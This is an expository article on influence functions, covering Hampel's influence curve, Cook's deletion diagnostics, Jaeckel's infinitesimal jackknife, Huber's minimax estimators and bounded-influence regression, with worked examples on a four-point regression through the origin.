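# Influence functions from robust statistics to deep networks

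## Data points, estimators and three ways to change a sample

An influence function measures how much a fitted model changes when one data point is given slightly more or less weight in the fitting. Statisticians developed the idea from the 1960s to the 1980s in two related fields, robust statistics and regression diagnostics. Robust statistics studies how far a few bad observations can distort an estimate, while regression diagnostics looks for the observations that a regression depends on most. In 2017 machine-learning researchers applied the idea to neural networks to trace their predictions back to their training data.

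The basic question is how a model fitted to n data points would differ if one of them had been left out. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked this about image classifiers: what would happen "if we did not have this training point"? The obvious method is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing the point and fitting the model again. This is easy for a straight line through a few dozen observations, but a large model requires a new training run for every point of interest, which Koh and Liang rule out as too slow.

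Another difficulty, which faster computers would not remove, is that people use "the influence of a data point" to refer to the effects of at least three different changes to the data. The changes are similar enough that writers mix them up, but they can give different numbers. We need a few terms and an example small enough to check by hand to separate them.

### A line through four points

An estimator is a rule that turns a data set into a number or a list of numbers. The average of a column of measurements is an estimator, and so is the procedure that turns a set of labelled photographs into the parameters of a neural network. Write θ for the parameters. (Neural network researchers also call a network's parameters its weights. In what follows a weight always belongs to a data point.)

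We can fit a straight line through the origin, y = θx, to the four data points (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 3) and (4, 8). The model has one parameter, the slope θ.

A loss is a number for how badly the model with parameters θ fits one data point z = (x, y). For the line, a convenient choice is half the squared error:

L(z, θ) = ½(y − θx)²

The half only cancels the 2 that appears on differentiating and doesn't affect which slope is best. The mean of the losses over all n points, written R(θ), is the average training loss, or the empirical risk in the older language of learning theory. The parameters that minimize it are the empirical risk minimizer, written θ̂.

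Statisticians call an estimator of this kind an M-estimator, where the M refers to maximum likelihood. The mean of a sample minimizes the sum of squared distances to the observations, and the median minimizes the sum of absolute distances, so both are M-estimators. One can also define an M-estimator by an equation. *The Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Jaeckel, 1972) gives as an example the value of θ at which the average of some function h(Xᵢ, θ) over the observations is zero. If h is the derivative of the log density, that value is the maximum likelihood estimate. If h is the derivative of a smooth loss, that value minimizes the average loss, provided the average loss has zero slope at only one point.

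For the four points, multiplying out the squares gives

R(θ) = 3.75θ² − 11.25θ + 9.75

Plotted against θ, this is a parabola that opens upward. The gradient is its slope at a given θ, here 7.5θ − 11.25. For a model with many parameters, the gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. The gradient is negative to the left of the lowest point, zero at that point, and positive to the right. Setting it to zero gives the least squares answer, the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x², which is 45/30 = 1.5.

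| Point | Fitted value 1.5x | Residual y − 1.5x | Gradient of the point's own loss at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| (3, 3) | 4.5 | −1.5 | 4.5 |
| (4, 8) | 6 | 2 | −8 |

The last column adds up to zero, as it must at the minimum, although no single entry is zero. A steeper slope would reduce the loss on (4, 8), a flatter one would reduce the losses on (2, 1) and (3, 3), and these effects cancel at 1.5. (The residuals add up to −1. They would add up to zero if the line had an intercept.) The points (2, 1) and (4, 8) miss the line by the same distance, 2, but the gradient for (4, 8) is twice as large in magnitude, because the same change in slope moves the line twice as far at x = 4 as at x = 2. The size of a residual is therefore a poor measure of what a point contributes to the fit.

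The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures the loss's curvature. With one parameter it is a single number. For the four points that number is 7.5, the mean of the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16, and it is the same at every θ because R is a parabola. With p parameters the Hessian is a p × p matrix whose entries measure how the slope with respect to each parameter changes as each parameter varies.

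The effect of a small change to one data point's weight depends on the curvature of the loss. The change is like tilting a bowl slightly, which moves the lowest point much farther in a shallow bowl than in a steep, narrow one. This is why the upweighting formula, the central result about influence on models fitted by minimizing a loss, multiplies a gradient by the inverse of the Hessian.

A function is convex if a straight segment between any two points of its graph never dips below the graph, and strictly convex if the segment stays above the graph everywhere between its ends. A strictly convex loss has at most one minimum. A Hessian is positive definite if the curvature is upward in every direction, and a positive definite matrix always has an inverse. With one parameter, "positive definite" means greater than zero. With two, it means the loss curves like a bowl rather than a trough, which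 is level along its length. Regression produces a trough when the model includes the same predictor twice. Raising one coefficient and lowering the other by the same amount then changes no fitted value, so the data cannot determine either coefficient.

Koh and Liang assume that the average loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, and that its Hessian at the minimum is positive definite. Strict convexity alone does not guarantee a positive definite Hessian. For example, the function θ⁴ is strictly convex, but its second derivative at the minimum is zero, so the Hessian cannot be inverted there. The four-point regression satisfies all of these assumptions. The training loss of a deep network is generally not convex, and much of the later dispute over influence functions stems from this.

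### Three changes to a sample

An ordinary fit treats all data points alike; each has weight 1/n. Jaeckel lets the weights vary, and writes the estimator as a function of the n weights as well as the n observations. The mean becomes the sum of the wᵢxᵢ over the sum of the wᵢ. The slope of a line through the origin becomes

θ(w) = Σ wᵢxᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢxᵢ²

and with all four weights at ¼ it is 1.5 again. Multiplying every weight by the same constant alters nothing, which Jaeckel makes a requirement. Some estimators need rewriting before they meet it. The usual formula for a sample variance, for example, contains an explicit n, and a count of observations has no obvious meaning once one of them counts for nine tenths. His version puts the sum of the weights where the n stood.

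With weights in hand, the three changes are easy to tell apart.

**Moving probability to an arbitrary point.** In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) treats an estimator as a function of a whole probability distribution F. F can be the sample, with probability 1/n on each observation, or an idealized population that nobody has sampled yet. Suppose F is scaled by 1 − ε and the freed probability ε is placed on a single point z. The influence curve gives, for each z, the rate at which the estimate starts to change as ε rises from zero. The point z can lie anywhere. In the four-point example it could be (10, 0), where there is no observation. The curve therefore describes how the estimator would respond if a small fraction of the data went wrong in a particular way. A statistician can study this before collecting any data, for instance when choosing between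 a mean and a median.

**Deleting a case.** Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, was concerned that the overall summary of a regression can mislead. The checks then in use gave an analyst two figures for each observation, the residual divided by its standard error and the variance of the residual, but no clear way to judge them together. Cook proposed removing the observation, recomputing the least squares coefficients and measuring how far they moved relative to their confidence region. This measure, now known as Cook's distance, shows whether the result from a particular data set depends on a particular observation. It does not involve a limit, because deletion reduces the observation's weight from 1/n to zero in one step.

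Deleting an observation leaves a coefficient undetermined if no other observation fixes it, and Cook warns that his measure is essentially undefined in such cases. Reducing the observation's weight avoids this, because an observation with any positive weight still fixes the coefficient.

**Changing a case's weight infinitesimally.** In an internal memorandum at Bell Laboratories, Jaeckel started from the jackknife, a general method for estimating the variance and reducing the bias of an estimate. The jackknife omits each observation in turn, recomputes the estimate and combines the n results. Omitting an observation gives it weight zero. Jaeckel instead gave it slightly less weight than the others and took the limit as the reduction went to zero. He wanted to know how much the estimate would vary from one sample to another, and used the derivative for each observation to work this out.

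Koh and Liang take the same kind of derivative and keep the results for each observation separate, to find which training points are most responsible for a given prediction. They add a small multiple of one training point's loss, εL(z, θ), to the average training loss and differentiate the minimizer with respect to ε at ε = 0. They then use the chain rule to calculate the effect on the loss for a test example.

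For the four-point data, with (4, 8) as the case under study, the changes look like this:

| Change | Weight on each of the other three points | Weight on (4, 8) | Weight on a new point z | Size of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move probability (Hampel) | (1 − ε)/4 | (1 − ε)/4 | ε | ε goes to zero |
| Delete (Cook) | ¼ | 0 | none | the whole weight |
| Lower the weight (Jaeckel) | ¼ | ¼ − ε | none | ε goes to zero |
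| Raise the weight (Koh and Liang) | ¼ | ¼ + ε | none | ε goes to zero |

The confusion is understandable because the rows coincide in some cases. Suppose that in the first row F is the sample itself and z is one of its points, (4, 8). Then (4, 8) has weight (1 − ε)/4 + ε and each of the other points has weight (1 − ε)/4. Dividing all the weights by 1 − ε doesn't change the fit, but it returns the other points to weight ¼ and gives (4, 8) weight ¼ + ε/(1 − ε). For small ε, ε/(1 − ε) is approximately ε, so this is approximately the change in the last row. The derivative that machine-learning researchers compute is therefore the influence curve with the sample in place of the population, evaluated at one of the sample's own points.

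The term "influence function" has two meanings. Hampel later used it for the influence curve, and machine-learning papers use it for the sample version. It is safest to use "influence curve" for Hampel's derivative at a general distribution and "influence function" for the derivative with respect to the weight of one training point.

In Jaeckel's notation, lowering an observation's weight by ε = 1/n removes it, which gives the ordinary jackknife. Koh and Liang use the opposite sign, treating removal as upweighting the point by −1/n. The derivative with respect to the weight gives the direction and rate at which the estimate first changes. Multiplying it by −1/n predicts the total change from deletion, assuming the estimate changes linearly with the weight.

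The derivative's prediction generally differs from the result of refitting. The weight of (4, 8) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula for θ(w), because removing a point also removes its contribution to the curvature, while the derivative uses the curvature from before the removal. With four points, removing one takes away a quarter of the data, so we should expect a visible gap between prediction and refit. Koh and Liang's experiment on handwritten digits had 55,000 training points, so removing one was a far smaller change. That helps, but the prediction can still be inaccurate for a point that contributes an unusually large share of the curvature.

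A fourth kind of change, altering a data point's value, needs no new method. Koh and Liang treat it as moving weight from the original point to an altered copy. But all these changes concern one point at a time, which limits what they can show. If the data contained (4, 8) twice, removing one copy would still leave the other pulling the line up, so an analyst who tested each copy separately could conclude that neither mattered much.

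Huber published his first paper on robust statistics in 1964. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, calls it the field's founding paper. Hampel finished a doctoral thesis on robust estimation in 1968. Jaeckel's memorandum is dated 30 June 1972, Hampel's article on the influence curve followed in 1974, and Cook's article on deletion appeared in February 1977. Cook and Weisberg extended the regression work in the early 1980s, and in 2017 Koh and Liang brought to neural networks a formula they credit to Cook and Weisberg.

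## Hampel's influence curve and gross-error sensitivity

Hampel's estimators are functions of a probability distribution because a derivative needs an input that can vary continuously. A distribution can vary this way because one can move an arbitrarily small amount of probability from one place to another, whereas a list of observations can change only by whole observations.

Mathematicians call such a function a functional and write its value at F as T(F). Nagy (2025), in *Robust Statistical Methods*, gives the mean, the median, the variance and the maximum likelihood estimator as examples. The mean functional returns the expected value of F, and the median functional returns the point m at which F(m) = ½, where F(m) is the probability of a value no larger than m.

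When F is the sample itself, statisticians call it the empirical distribution, Fₙ. The mean of Fₙ is the sample average, and its variance is the sum of squared deviations divided by n rather than the n − 1 in the textbook formula. Nagy points out that Fₙ does not record the order of the observations, so this approach doesn't suit time series.

The estimate is then T(Fₙ), and the population quantity that it approaches as the sample grows is T(F).

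### The curves of the mean, the median and an M-estimator

Write δₓ for the distribution with all its probability at the single point x. Moving a fraction ε of the probability to x turns F into the mixture (1 − ε)F + εδₓ, and the influence curve is

IC(x; T, F) = lim [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε, as ε goes to zero from above

Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, describes this limit as a special case of the Gâteaux derivative, the derivative of a functional in one chosen direction. Each x gives a different direction, and plotting the limit against x produces the influence curve.

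**The mean.** Let μ be the mean of F. The mean of the mixture is (1 − ε)μ + εx, so it differs from μ by exactly ε(x − μ). Dividing by ε gives

IC(x) = x − μ

The influence curve of the mean is a straight line with no upper or lower limit. A small fraction of bad data can therefore shift the mean by any amount if the bad values are extreme enough.

**The median.** Let m be the median of F and f its density, and suppose x lies above m. For small ε the new median t is still below x, so only the F part of the mixture has probability below t, and t must satisfy (1 − ε)F(t) = ½. Hence F(t) = 1/(2(1 − ε)), which is approximately ½ + ε/2. Near m, moving t by a distance d raises F(t) by about f(m)d, so t has to move by ε/(2f(m)). If x lies below m, the same argument gives an equal shift downward. Therefore

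IC(x) = 1/(2f(m)) for x above m, and −1/(2f(m)) for x below m

The median's influence curve is a step function. A value of 1,000 has the same effect as a value just above the median, because the effect depends only on which side of the median the value lies. At the standard normal distribution, the density at the median is 1/√(2π), about 0.399. The size of the influence on either side is half the reciprocal of that density, which is √(π/2), about 1.25.

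**A one-parameter M-estimator.** The score ψ(x, θ) is the derivative of the loss with its sign reversed, and T(F) is the θ at which the average score under F is zero. Write g(θ) for that average. Under the mixture the equation becomes

(1 − ε)g(θ) + εψ(x, θ) = 0

Now differentiate with respect to ε at ε = 0, remembering that the solution θ moves as well. This gives −g(T) + ψ(x, T) + g′(T) · IC(x) = 0, where T is short for T(F). The first term is zero by the definition of T, which leaves

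IC(x) = ψ(x, T) / (−g′(T))

The curve is the score at x divided by the negative of the score's expected slope in θ, which makes the divisor positive. For the mean, the score is x − θ and the divisor is 1. For the median, the score is +1 if x is above θ and −1 if x is below. This score is flat except at its jump, but its average, 1 − 2F(θ), has slope −2f(m) at the median m, so the divisor is 2f(m), as before.

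The formula also applies to the four-point line through the origin from the previous section. The score at a point (x, y) is x(y − θx). The Hessian is the expected derivative of the score with respect to θ, with its sign reversed, and equals 7.5. With the fitted slope of 1.5, a point at (10, 0) has influence 10 × (0 − 15)/7.5 = −20. Moving 1 per cent of the weight to that point should therefore lower the fitted slope by about 0.2. The exact decrease is 0.178.

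### How the curve gives the variance of an estimate

The influence curve also determines how precise an estimator is in large samples. For a distribution G close to F, the first-order approximation is

T(G) ≈ T(F) + the average of IC(x; T, F) when x follows G

This is the start of a von Mises expansion, the analogue of a Taylor series for functionals. The average of IC under F is zero, so it does not need to be subtracted. When G is the empirical distribution Fₙ of the sample, the error of the estimate, T(Fₙ) − T(F), is approximately the average of the n values IC(xᵢ).

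Those n values are independent and have mean zero, so their average has variance equal to the mean of IC² divided by n. As Loh sets out, √n times the error then approaches a normal distribution with variance

A(T, F) = the mean of IC(x; T, F)² under F

For the mean, the asymptotic variance ∫IC² dF is the variance of F. For the median, IC² is 1/(4f(m)²) everywhere, so the asymptotic variance is also 1/(4f(m)²), which at the standard normal is π/2, or about 1.57. The mean's variance divided by the median's is then 2/π, about 0.64, so on exactly normal data the median of 100 observations is about as precise as the mean of 64.

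The variance functional shows what the approximation leaves out. Its influence curve is (x − μ)² − σ², where σ² is the variance of F, and a line of algebra gives

variance of Fₙ − σ² = average of [(xᵢ − μ)² − σ²] − (x̄ − μ)²

with x̄ for the sample average. The first term on the right is the average of the influence curve and the second is the remainder. For 100 standard normal observations, the first term is typically around 0.14 in size and the remainder around 0.01. The existence of the limit at every x does not guarantee such a small remainder, and theorems on the variance add conditions on T to secure it.

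Because the variance formula averages the square of the curve, it also shows which estimators lose precision when the data have slightly longer tails than the model. Nagy works through an early twentieth-century dispute in which Ronald Fisher estimated σ from squared deviations and Arthur Eddington preferred absolute deviations. On exactly normal data, Fisher's estimator is about 12 per cent more efficient. That advantage disappears if two observations in a thousand come from a normal distribution three times as wide, and if 5 per cent do, Eddington's estimator is twice as efficient. Fisher's estimator loses more precision because its curve grows with the square of the distance from the mean, while the curve of Eddington's grows only in proportion to the distance.

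The same reversal occurs between the mean and the median, but it takes more contamination. When the contaminating distribution is three times as wide as the main one, the median becomes more efficient than the mean at about 10 per cent contamination. When it is five times as wide, this happens at about 2.6 per cent. An analyst might not notice the contamination in a plot, since Nagy finds a normal density with 15 per cent of the threefold contamination hard to tell from a pure one.

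### Versions computed from a sample

The influence curve depends on F, which an analyst with real data does not know. There are two common substitutes.

The sensitivity curve keeps a finite step. Take n − 1 observations, add one at x, and multiply the change in the estimate by n:

SCₙ(x) = n[T(x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, x) − T(x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

The added observation has weight 1/n, and the weight of each of the others falls from 1/(n − 1) to 1/n. The sensitivity curve is therefore the quotient in the definition of the influence curve, with ε = 1/n and the empirical distribution of the other n − 1 observations in place of F. The empirical influence curve keeps the limit as ε → 0 and replaces F with Fₙ. A von Mises expansion around the sample distribution instead of the population distribution connects the two curves. Its first-order term is the empirical influence curve, and the sensitivity curve also includes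 the higher-order terms, which usually shrink as n grows.

With few observations the gap can be large. For the four-point line, adding a fifth point at (1, 0) lowers the slope from 1.5 to 45/31 ≈ 1.452, so the sensitivity curve there is about −0.24, fairly close to the empirical influence curve's −0.2. At (10, 0) the sensitivity curve is only −5.8, while the empirical influence curve is −20. Adding that point raises the sum of squared x-values from 30 to 130, and the derivative does not include this extra curvature.

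Replacing F with Fₙ does not work for the median. The sample −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 has median 0, and the median stays at exactly 0 if less than one sixth of the total weight is moved to any point above zero. The same holds below zero, so the empirical influence curve is zero everywhere, although the population curve is a step whose two levels are far from zero. The empirical curve fails because the population formula divides by a density, and Fₙ, which puts all its weight on separate points, has none. The sensitivity curve for the same sample rises in a straight line from −3 at x = −1 to 3 at x = 1 and is flat beyond, which is at least the right shape. Replacing F with Fₙ is safe only for estimators that respond smoothly to changes in weight. This matters when the aim is to estimate a variance from the sample alone, as Jaeckel wanted to do.

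### Measures of robustness

Several numbers summarize different weaknesses of an estimator. The most important is the gross-error sensitivity

γ* = the largest absolute value of IC(x; T, F) over all x

where a "gross error" is a value that is badly wrong, such as a misplaced decimal point. If a small fraction ε of the data is bad, the estimate moves by at most about εγ*, wherever the bad data lie. The mean has infinite γ*. The median has γ* = √(π/2), about 1.25, at the standard normal. Loh gives a theorem that no other M-estimator of location in a very wide class does as well, for the normal and for other smooth symmetric distributions whose log density is concave.

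The local-shift sensitivity λ* is the steepest slope between any two points of the curve. It measures the effect of moving an observation slightly, as rounding does. The mean has λ* = 1 and the median has an infinite λ*, which reverses their ranking by gross-error sensitivity. The median's λ* is infinite because its curve jumps at the centre, where an observation that moves slightly across the median changes the sign of its influence but not the size.

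The rejection point ρ* is the distance from the centre beyond which the curve is zero, so an observation further out has no effect. It is infinite for the mean and also for the median, which limits the effect of an outlier but never removes it.

All of these quantities come from a derivative, so they describe contamination in amounts close to zero. The breakdown point, which concerns larger amounts, is the smallest fraction of bad data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. A single bad observation can do this to the mean, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/n, which approaches 0 as the sample grows. In a sample of five, two bad values cannot move the median outside the range of the original data, but three can. The median's breakdown point approaches ½ in large samples, and no estimator can do better if adding a constant to every observation adds the same constant to the estimate. Loh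 instead defines the breakdown point as the largest fraction of bad data that an estimator can withstand, which differs by one observation.

Loh calls the breakdown point a very rough notion that does not depend on the distribution. It separates estimates that stay finite from those that don't, but a finite estimate can still be useless.

### A tangent and the distance to the nearest singularity

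In *Robust Statistics*, Hampel, Ronchetti and colleagues (1986) related the influence function to the breakdown point with a graph, on a page that Loh reproduces. The graph plots the estimate against the distance from the model distribution. The influence function gives the tangent at the starting point, and the breakdown point is the distance to the nearest singularity, where the estimate goes to infinity. On the same page, they credit Huber with a comparison to a bridge. A small disturbance should have a small effect on the bridge. The influence function measures the effect of an infinitesimal disturbance, and the breakdown point is how large a disturbance can be before the bridge collapses.

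This graph has an exact formula for the median at the standard normal. The worst contamination puts the whole fraction ε far out on one side, which moves the median to the point t where the normal distribution function equals 1/(2(1 − ε)).

| Fraction of bad data ε | Shift predicted by the tangent, 1.25ε | Actual worst shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.140 |
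| 0.25 | 0.313 | 0.431 |
| 0.40 | 0.501 | 0.967 |
| 0.49 | 0.614 | 2.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.627 | unlimited |

Hampel and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that, for M-estimators in simple location models, the tangent tends to be quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still seems usable up to half of it. For the median, those limits are 12.5 and 25 per cent. The tangent is about 13 per cent too small at the lower limit and about 27 per cent too small at the upper one, where it is only a rough approximation.

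The tangent can also overestimate the change. According to the derivative, moving a tenth of the weight in the four-point regression to (10, 0) should lower the slope by 2, from 1.5 to −0.5. The slope actually falls to 0.60, and no amount of weight at (10, 0) could make it negative.

An estimator with a bounded influence curve can still have a low breakdown point. The α-trimmed mean discards the smallest and the largest fraction α of the observations and averages the rest. With α = 1 per cent, its influence curve at the standard normal is x/0.98 in the middle and flat beyond ±2.33, where trimming starts. The curve is not zero there because a far point on the right, though discarded itself, keeps in the average a large good value that would otherwise have been discarded. The gross-error sensitivity is about 2.4, but the breakdown point is only 1 per cent. In a sample of 100, the estimator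 discards one value at each end. If two observations on the same side are wildly wrong, one stays in the average and can shift it without limit, whereas the influence curve predicts a shift of at most 0.05 from 2 per cent contamination.

| Estimator at the standard normal | γ* | λ* | Variance A | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | infinite | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1% trimmed mean | 2.37 | 1.02 | 1.004 | 0.01 |
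| Median | 1.25 | infinite | 1.57 | ½ |

An analyst who looked only at γ* and the variance might well pick the trimmed mean, which loses almost no efficiency on normal data. Whether that is wise depends on how much bad data to expect, which the influence curve doesn't show.

### Huber's minimax approach

Huber had fixed a contamination fraction ε in advance and considered every distribution of the form (1 − ε)F₀ + εH, where F₀ is the model, such as the normal, and H can be anything within a stated class. He judged each estimator by its worst performance over this neighbourhood of F₀ and looked for the one whose worst performance was least bad. This is a minimax problem, a game in which the statistician chooses the estimator and an opponent chooses H.

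The median has the smallest worst-case bias of all estimators that shift along with the data. Loh outlines the argument. Let b be the largest shift of the median for the given ε. The neighbourhood contains two copies of the same distribution, one centred at b and the other at −b. Any estimator that shifts along with the data must give answers 2b apart for the two copies. Since the true centre is 0 for both, the estimator is wrong by at least b on one of them.

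Huber's main result identifies the estimators with the smallest worst-case variance. *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (Huber, 1992, a reprint of the 1964 article) describes them as intermediaries between the sample mean and the sample median. For the normal model, the estimator's score is the distance x − θ, cut off at k and −k. Small residuals count in proportion to their size, as in the mean, and large ones count only up to a ceiling, as in the median. The least favorable density, which makes the variance largest, is normal in the middle with exponential tails, and the score is exactly the maximum likelihood score for that density.

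The ceiling k falls as the contamination ε rises, from about 1.95 standard deviations at 1 per cent to about 1.40 at 5 per cent and 1.14 at 10 per cent. With k = 1.40, the asymptotic variance is 1.05 on exactly normal data and at most 1.26 with 5 per cent contamination. The corresponding figures for the median are 1.57 and 1.74. The mean has a variance of 1 on normal data, about 5 per cent less than the estimator with k = 1.40, but its variance under contamination has no upper limit.

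The limit depends on the assumption that H is symmetric, which Huber needed to make the problem tractable. Symmetric contamination increases the spread of an estimate without shifting its centre, but real errors often fall on one side. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001) later removed this restriction in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location* by allowing nonsymmetric distributions and minimizing a combination of bias and variance.

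Loh also points out that Huber's solution relies heavily on the convenient form of the normal density, and that it was unclear how to make other procedures robust. Hampel's derivative exists for most parametric models, but it describes only small ε. When ε is small, the worst shift over Huber's neighbourhood is approximately εγ*, so an estimator that minimizes one approximately minimizes the other, and both criteria select the median. The two approaches also agree on the compromise between bias and variance for the normal model. Hampel minimized the variance at the model subject to an upper limit on γ*, and the solution is again Huber's cut-off score, with k now set by that limit instead of by a guess at the fraction of bad data.

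## Estimators built to bound influence

Hampel's problem of minimizing the variance under a limit on the gross-error sensitivity γ* makes sense for any model distribution F, not only the normal. Given a cap c on γ*, the task is to find the estimator T that

minimizes the mean of IC(x; T, F)² under F, subject to |IC(x; T, F)| ≤ c for every x

The quantity to minimize is the asymptotic variance.

### Clipping the likelihood score

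Without the cap, the answer is maximum likelihood. Its influence curve is proportional to the likelihood score s(x), the derivative of the log density with respect to the parameter. If the score has no upper limit, maximum likelihood violates every cap. Nagy proves a result known as Hampel's lemma, which gives the best replacement:

ψ(x) = s(x) − a, cut off at b and −b

The constant a keeps the average of ψ at zero under the model, so the estimator still converges to the right value. The cut-off b depends on the cap.

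The proof is short. Multiplying ψ by a constant doesn't change the estimator, so we can scale every candidate ψ to make the mean of ψs equal to the same number d. The influence curve is then ψ/d, and the cap becomes |ψ| ≤ b with b = cd. Since ψ has mean zero,

mean of (s − a − ψ)² = mean of (s − a)² + mean of ψ² − 2d

Only the middle term on the right differs between candidates, and it is proportional to the variance, so the candidate with the smallest variance is the closest to s − a. The closest ψ that stays between −b and b equals s − a wherever s − a is within those limits, and equals the nearer limit everywhere else.

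For the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, the score is x − θ. By symmetry, a = 0, and clipping the score gives Huber's estimator. Here d is the probability that a standard normal value lies within b of zero, so γ* = b/(2Φ(b) − 1), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. As b falls from infinity to zero, the estimator changes from the mean to the median, whose γ* is the lowest cap any estimator can meet.

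The constant a matters when the score is asymmetric. For the standard deviation of a normal distribution, the score at σ = 1 is x² − 1, which has no upper limit but never falls below −1. A loose cap therefore cuts only the top of the score, while a tight one also cuts the bottom.

| Estimator of a normal mean | Cut-off b | Sensitivity γ* | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | none | infinite | 100% |
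| Huber | 2 | 2.10 | 99% |
| Huber | 1.345 | 1.64 | 95% |
| Huber | 1 | 1.46 | 90% |
| Huber | 0.5 | 1.31 | 79% |
| Median | limit as b → 0 | 1.25 | 64% |

Giving up 5 per cent of the efficiency is enough to reduce the sensitivity from infinity to 1.64. Moving on to the median lowers it by less than a quarter and loses another 31 percentage points of efficiency. Yu, Yao and Bai (2014) report in *Robust Linear Regression* that Huber recommended a cut-off of 1.345 in practice.

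### Residual and position in regression

A regression case can be unusual in its response, in its predictors or in both. In least squares, the influence of a case (x, y) on the coefficients is

IC(x, y) = H⁻¹x · (y − xᵀθ)

where H is the average of xxᵀ. The second factor is the residual, and the first depends only on the position of the case among the predictors. Welsch (1980), in *Regression Sensitivity Analysis and Bounded-Influence Estimation*, reached the same product by giving one case a weight and differentiating the fit with respect to it. The effect on the case's own fitted value is its residual times its leverage, the weight that its response has in that fitted value. If the leverage is large, a small residual can go with a large influence.

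Huber regression clips large residuals but does not limit the effect of an extreme x-value. For the line with slope 1.5 fitted to the four points, a cut-off of 2.5 affects none of the residuals, so the slope and curvature stay the same. The influence of a case at (10, 0) is then −3.3 instead of −20. At (100, 0) it is −33, and its magnitude keeps growing in proportion to x.

One such case can determine the whole fit. Suppose we add a fifth case at x = 1,000. Huber regression sets the slope so that the sum of x times the clipped residual is zero. The four original cases can contribute at most 2.5 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 25 to that sum, and the new case contributes 1,000 times its clipped residual, so that residual can be at most 0.025 in size. The line therefore has to pass almost exactly through the new case, whatever its response is.

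Mizera and Müller find that when the predictors can be corrupted, every M-estimator whose ψ never decreases, including Huber's, has the same breakdown point as least squares, one case in N. When the predictors are fixed, as in an experiment with set doses, these estimators can reach the highest breakdown points possible. Smucler (2016), in *Asymptotic Statistical Properties of Redescending M-estimators in Linear Models with Increasing Dimension*, also distinguishes outliers in the response from outliers in the predictors.

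### Estimators that also downweight position

Write r for a case's residual, divided by an estimate of the residuals' scale. Huber regression solves Σψ(rᵢ)xᵢ = 0. Colin Mallows added a weight that depends only on position:

Σ w(xᵢ) ψ(rᵢ) xᵢ = 0

The weight w(x) shrinks fast enough to keep w(x)x bounded. But a remote case loses weight even if it lies on the line that the other cases follow, and such cases carry a lot of information about the slope.

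Fred Schweppe's version puts the weight in two places:

Σ w(xᵢ) ψ(rᵢ/w(xᵢ)) xᵢ = 0

With Huber's ψ, this clips the residual at b·w(x) instead of b. A remote case has a lower limit, but it keeps its full weight as long as its residual is within that limit.

We can compare the versions on the four-point line, with w(x) = 1 for |x| ≤ 4 and w(x) = 4/|x| for |x| > 4. The original fit again does not change. The entries are influences on the slope.

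| Position of the case | Least squares | Huber | Mallows | Schweppe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | −20 | −3.3 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| (100, 0) | −2,000 | −33 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| (10, 15.5), close to the line | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.67 |

Yu and colleagues cite a proof that Schweppe's version is inconsistent when the errors are skewed, meaning that it converges to the wrong value as the sample grows. The average of a clipped skewed error depends on the ceiling, and here the ceiling varies with the predictors, so clipping biases the slope estimates.

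Hampel's lemma points to a particular choice of weights. With normal errors, the likelihood score for a slope is the product of the residual and x, so the lemma says to clip the product. William Krasker and Roy Welsch extended this to several coefficients with the weight

min{1, a / (|r| √(xᵀA⁻¹x))}

which multiplies the case's term in the least squares equations. The square root measures how remote the case is, and a is the bound. A case keeps full weight unless its residual and its remoteness together exceed the bound. The matrix A depends on how much the bound cuts, so an algorithm has to find it by iteration.

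Krasker (1980), in *Estimation in Linear Regression Models with Disparate Data Points*, had already presented an estimator with limited sensitivity and an efficiency property. With several coefficients, "smallest variance" is ambiguous because an estimator can be more precise than another for one coefficient and less precise for a different one. Krasker and Welsch (1982) derived a condition that any estimator must meet to be best for all coefficients at once under the bound, but this condition doesn't establish that such an estimator exists.

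Welsch tried a simple one-step version on house prices in 506 Boston census tracts, data that economists had used to estimate how much people would pay for cleaner air. He deleted each tract in turn and measured how far its fitted value moved, in units of that value's standard error. For one tract in Charlestown, the change was 1.66 under least squares, 1.20 with Huber's weights and 0.13 with bounded influence. The pollution coefficient was −63.8 under least squares, −50.4 with Huber's estimator and −51.2 with bounded influence. No tract had undue influence on this coefficient, so clipping the residuals had been enough. Huber's estimator and bounded influence differed more on the crime coefficient, which depended on a few remote tracts. It was −0.0119 under least squares, −0.0110 with Huber's estimator and −0.0141 with bounded influence.

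Krasker (1980), in *Some Comments on the Papers by Welsch and Hill*, argued against simply deleting the troublesome tracts, because unless a case proves to be an error, the analyst doesn't know what to do with it. Keeping it may bias the fit, and dropping it may waste much of the information. Limiting its influence avoids having to choose between the two. It also makes the case easier to spot, because a case that can't pull the fit towards itself has a large residual.

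Huber was less convinced and remarked that bounded-influence regression was not concerned with gross errors in the explanatory variables. Krasker and Welsch (1983) wrote in *Comment* that the remark surprised them because Huber's own minimax framework assumed error-free predictors.

### Breakdown with many predictors

The main objection to these estimators is that they can fail when there is more bad data. Ricardo Maronna, Oscar Bustos and Víctor Yohai showed in 1979 that the breakdown point of a bounded-influence estimator with a nondecreasing ψ falls towards zero as the number of predictors grows. Yu and colleagues put the limit on the breakdown point of the Mallows and Schweppe estimators at 1/(p + 1), where p is the number of parameters.

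Roughly, the bound limits how far each case can push the estimate. The good cases spread their pushes over p directions, but bad cases can all push in the same one. As p grows, it therefore takes fewer bad cases to outweigh the good ones in a single direction.

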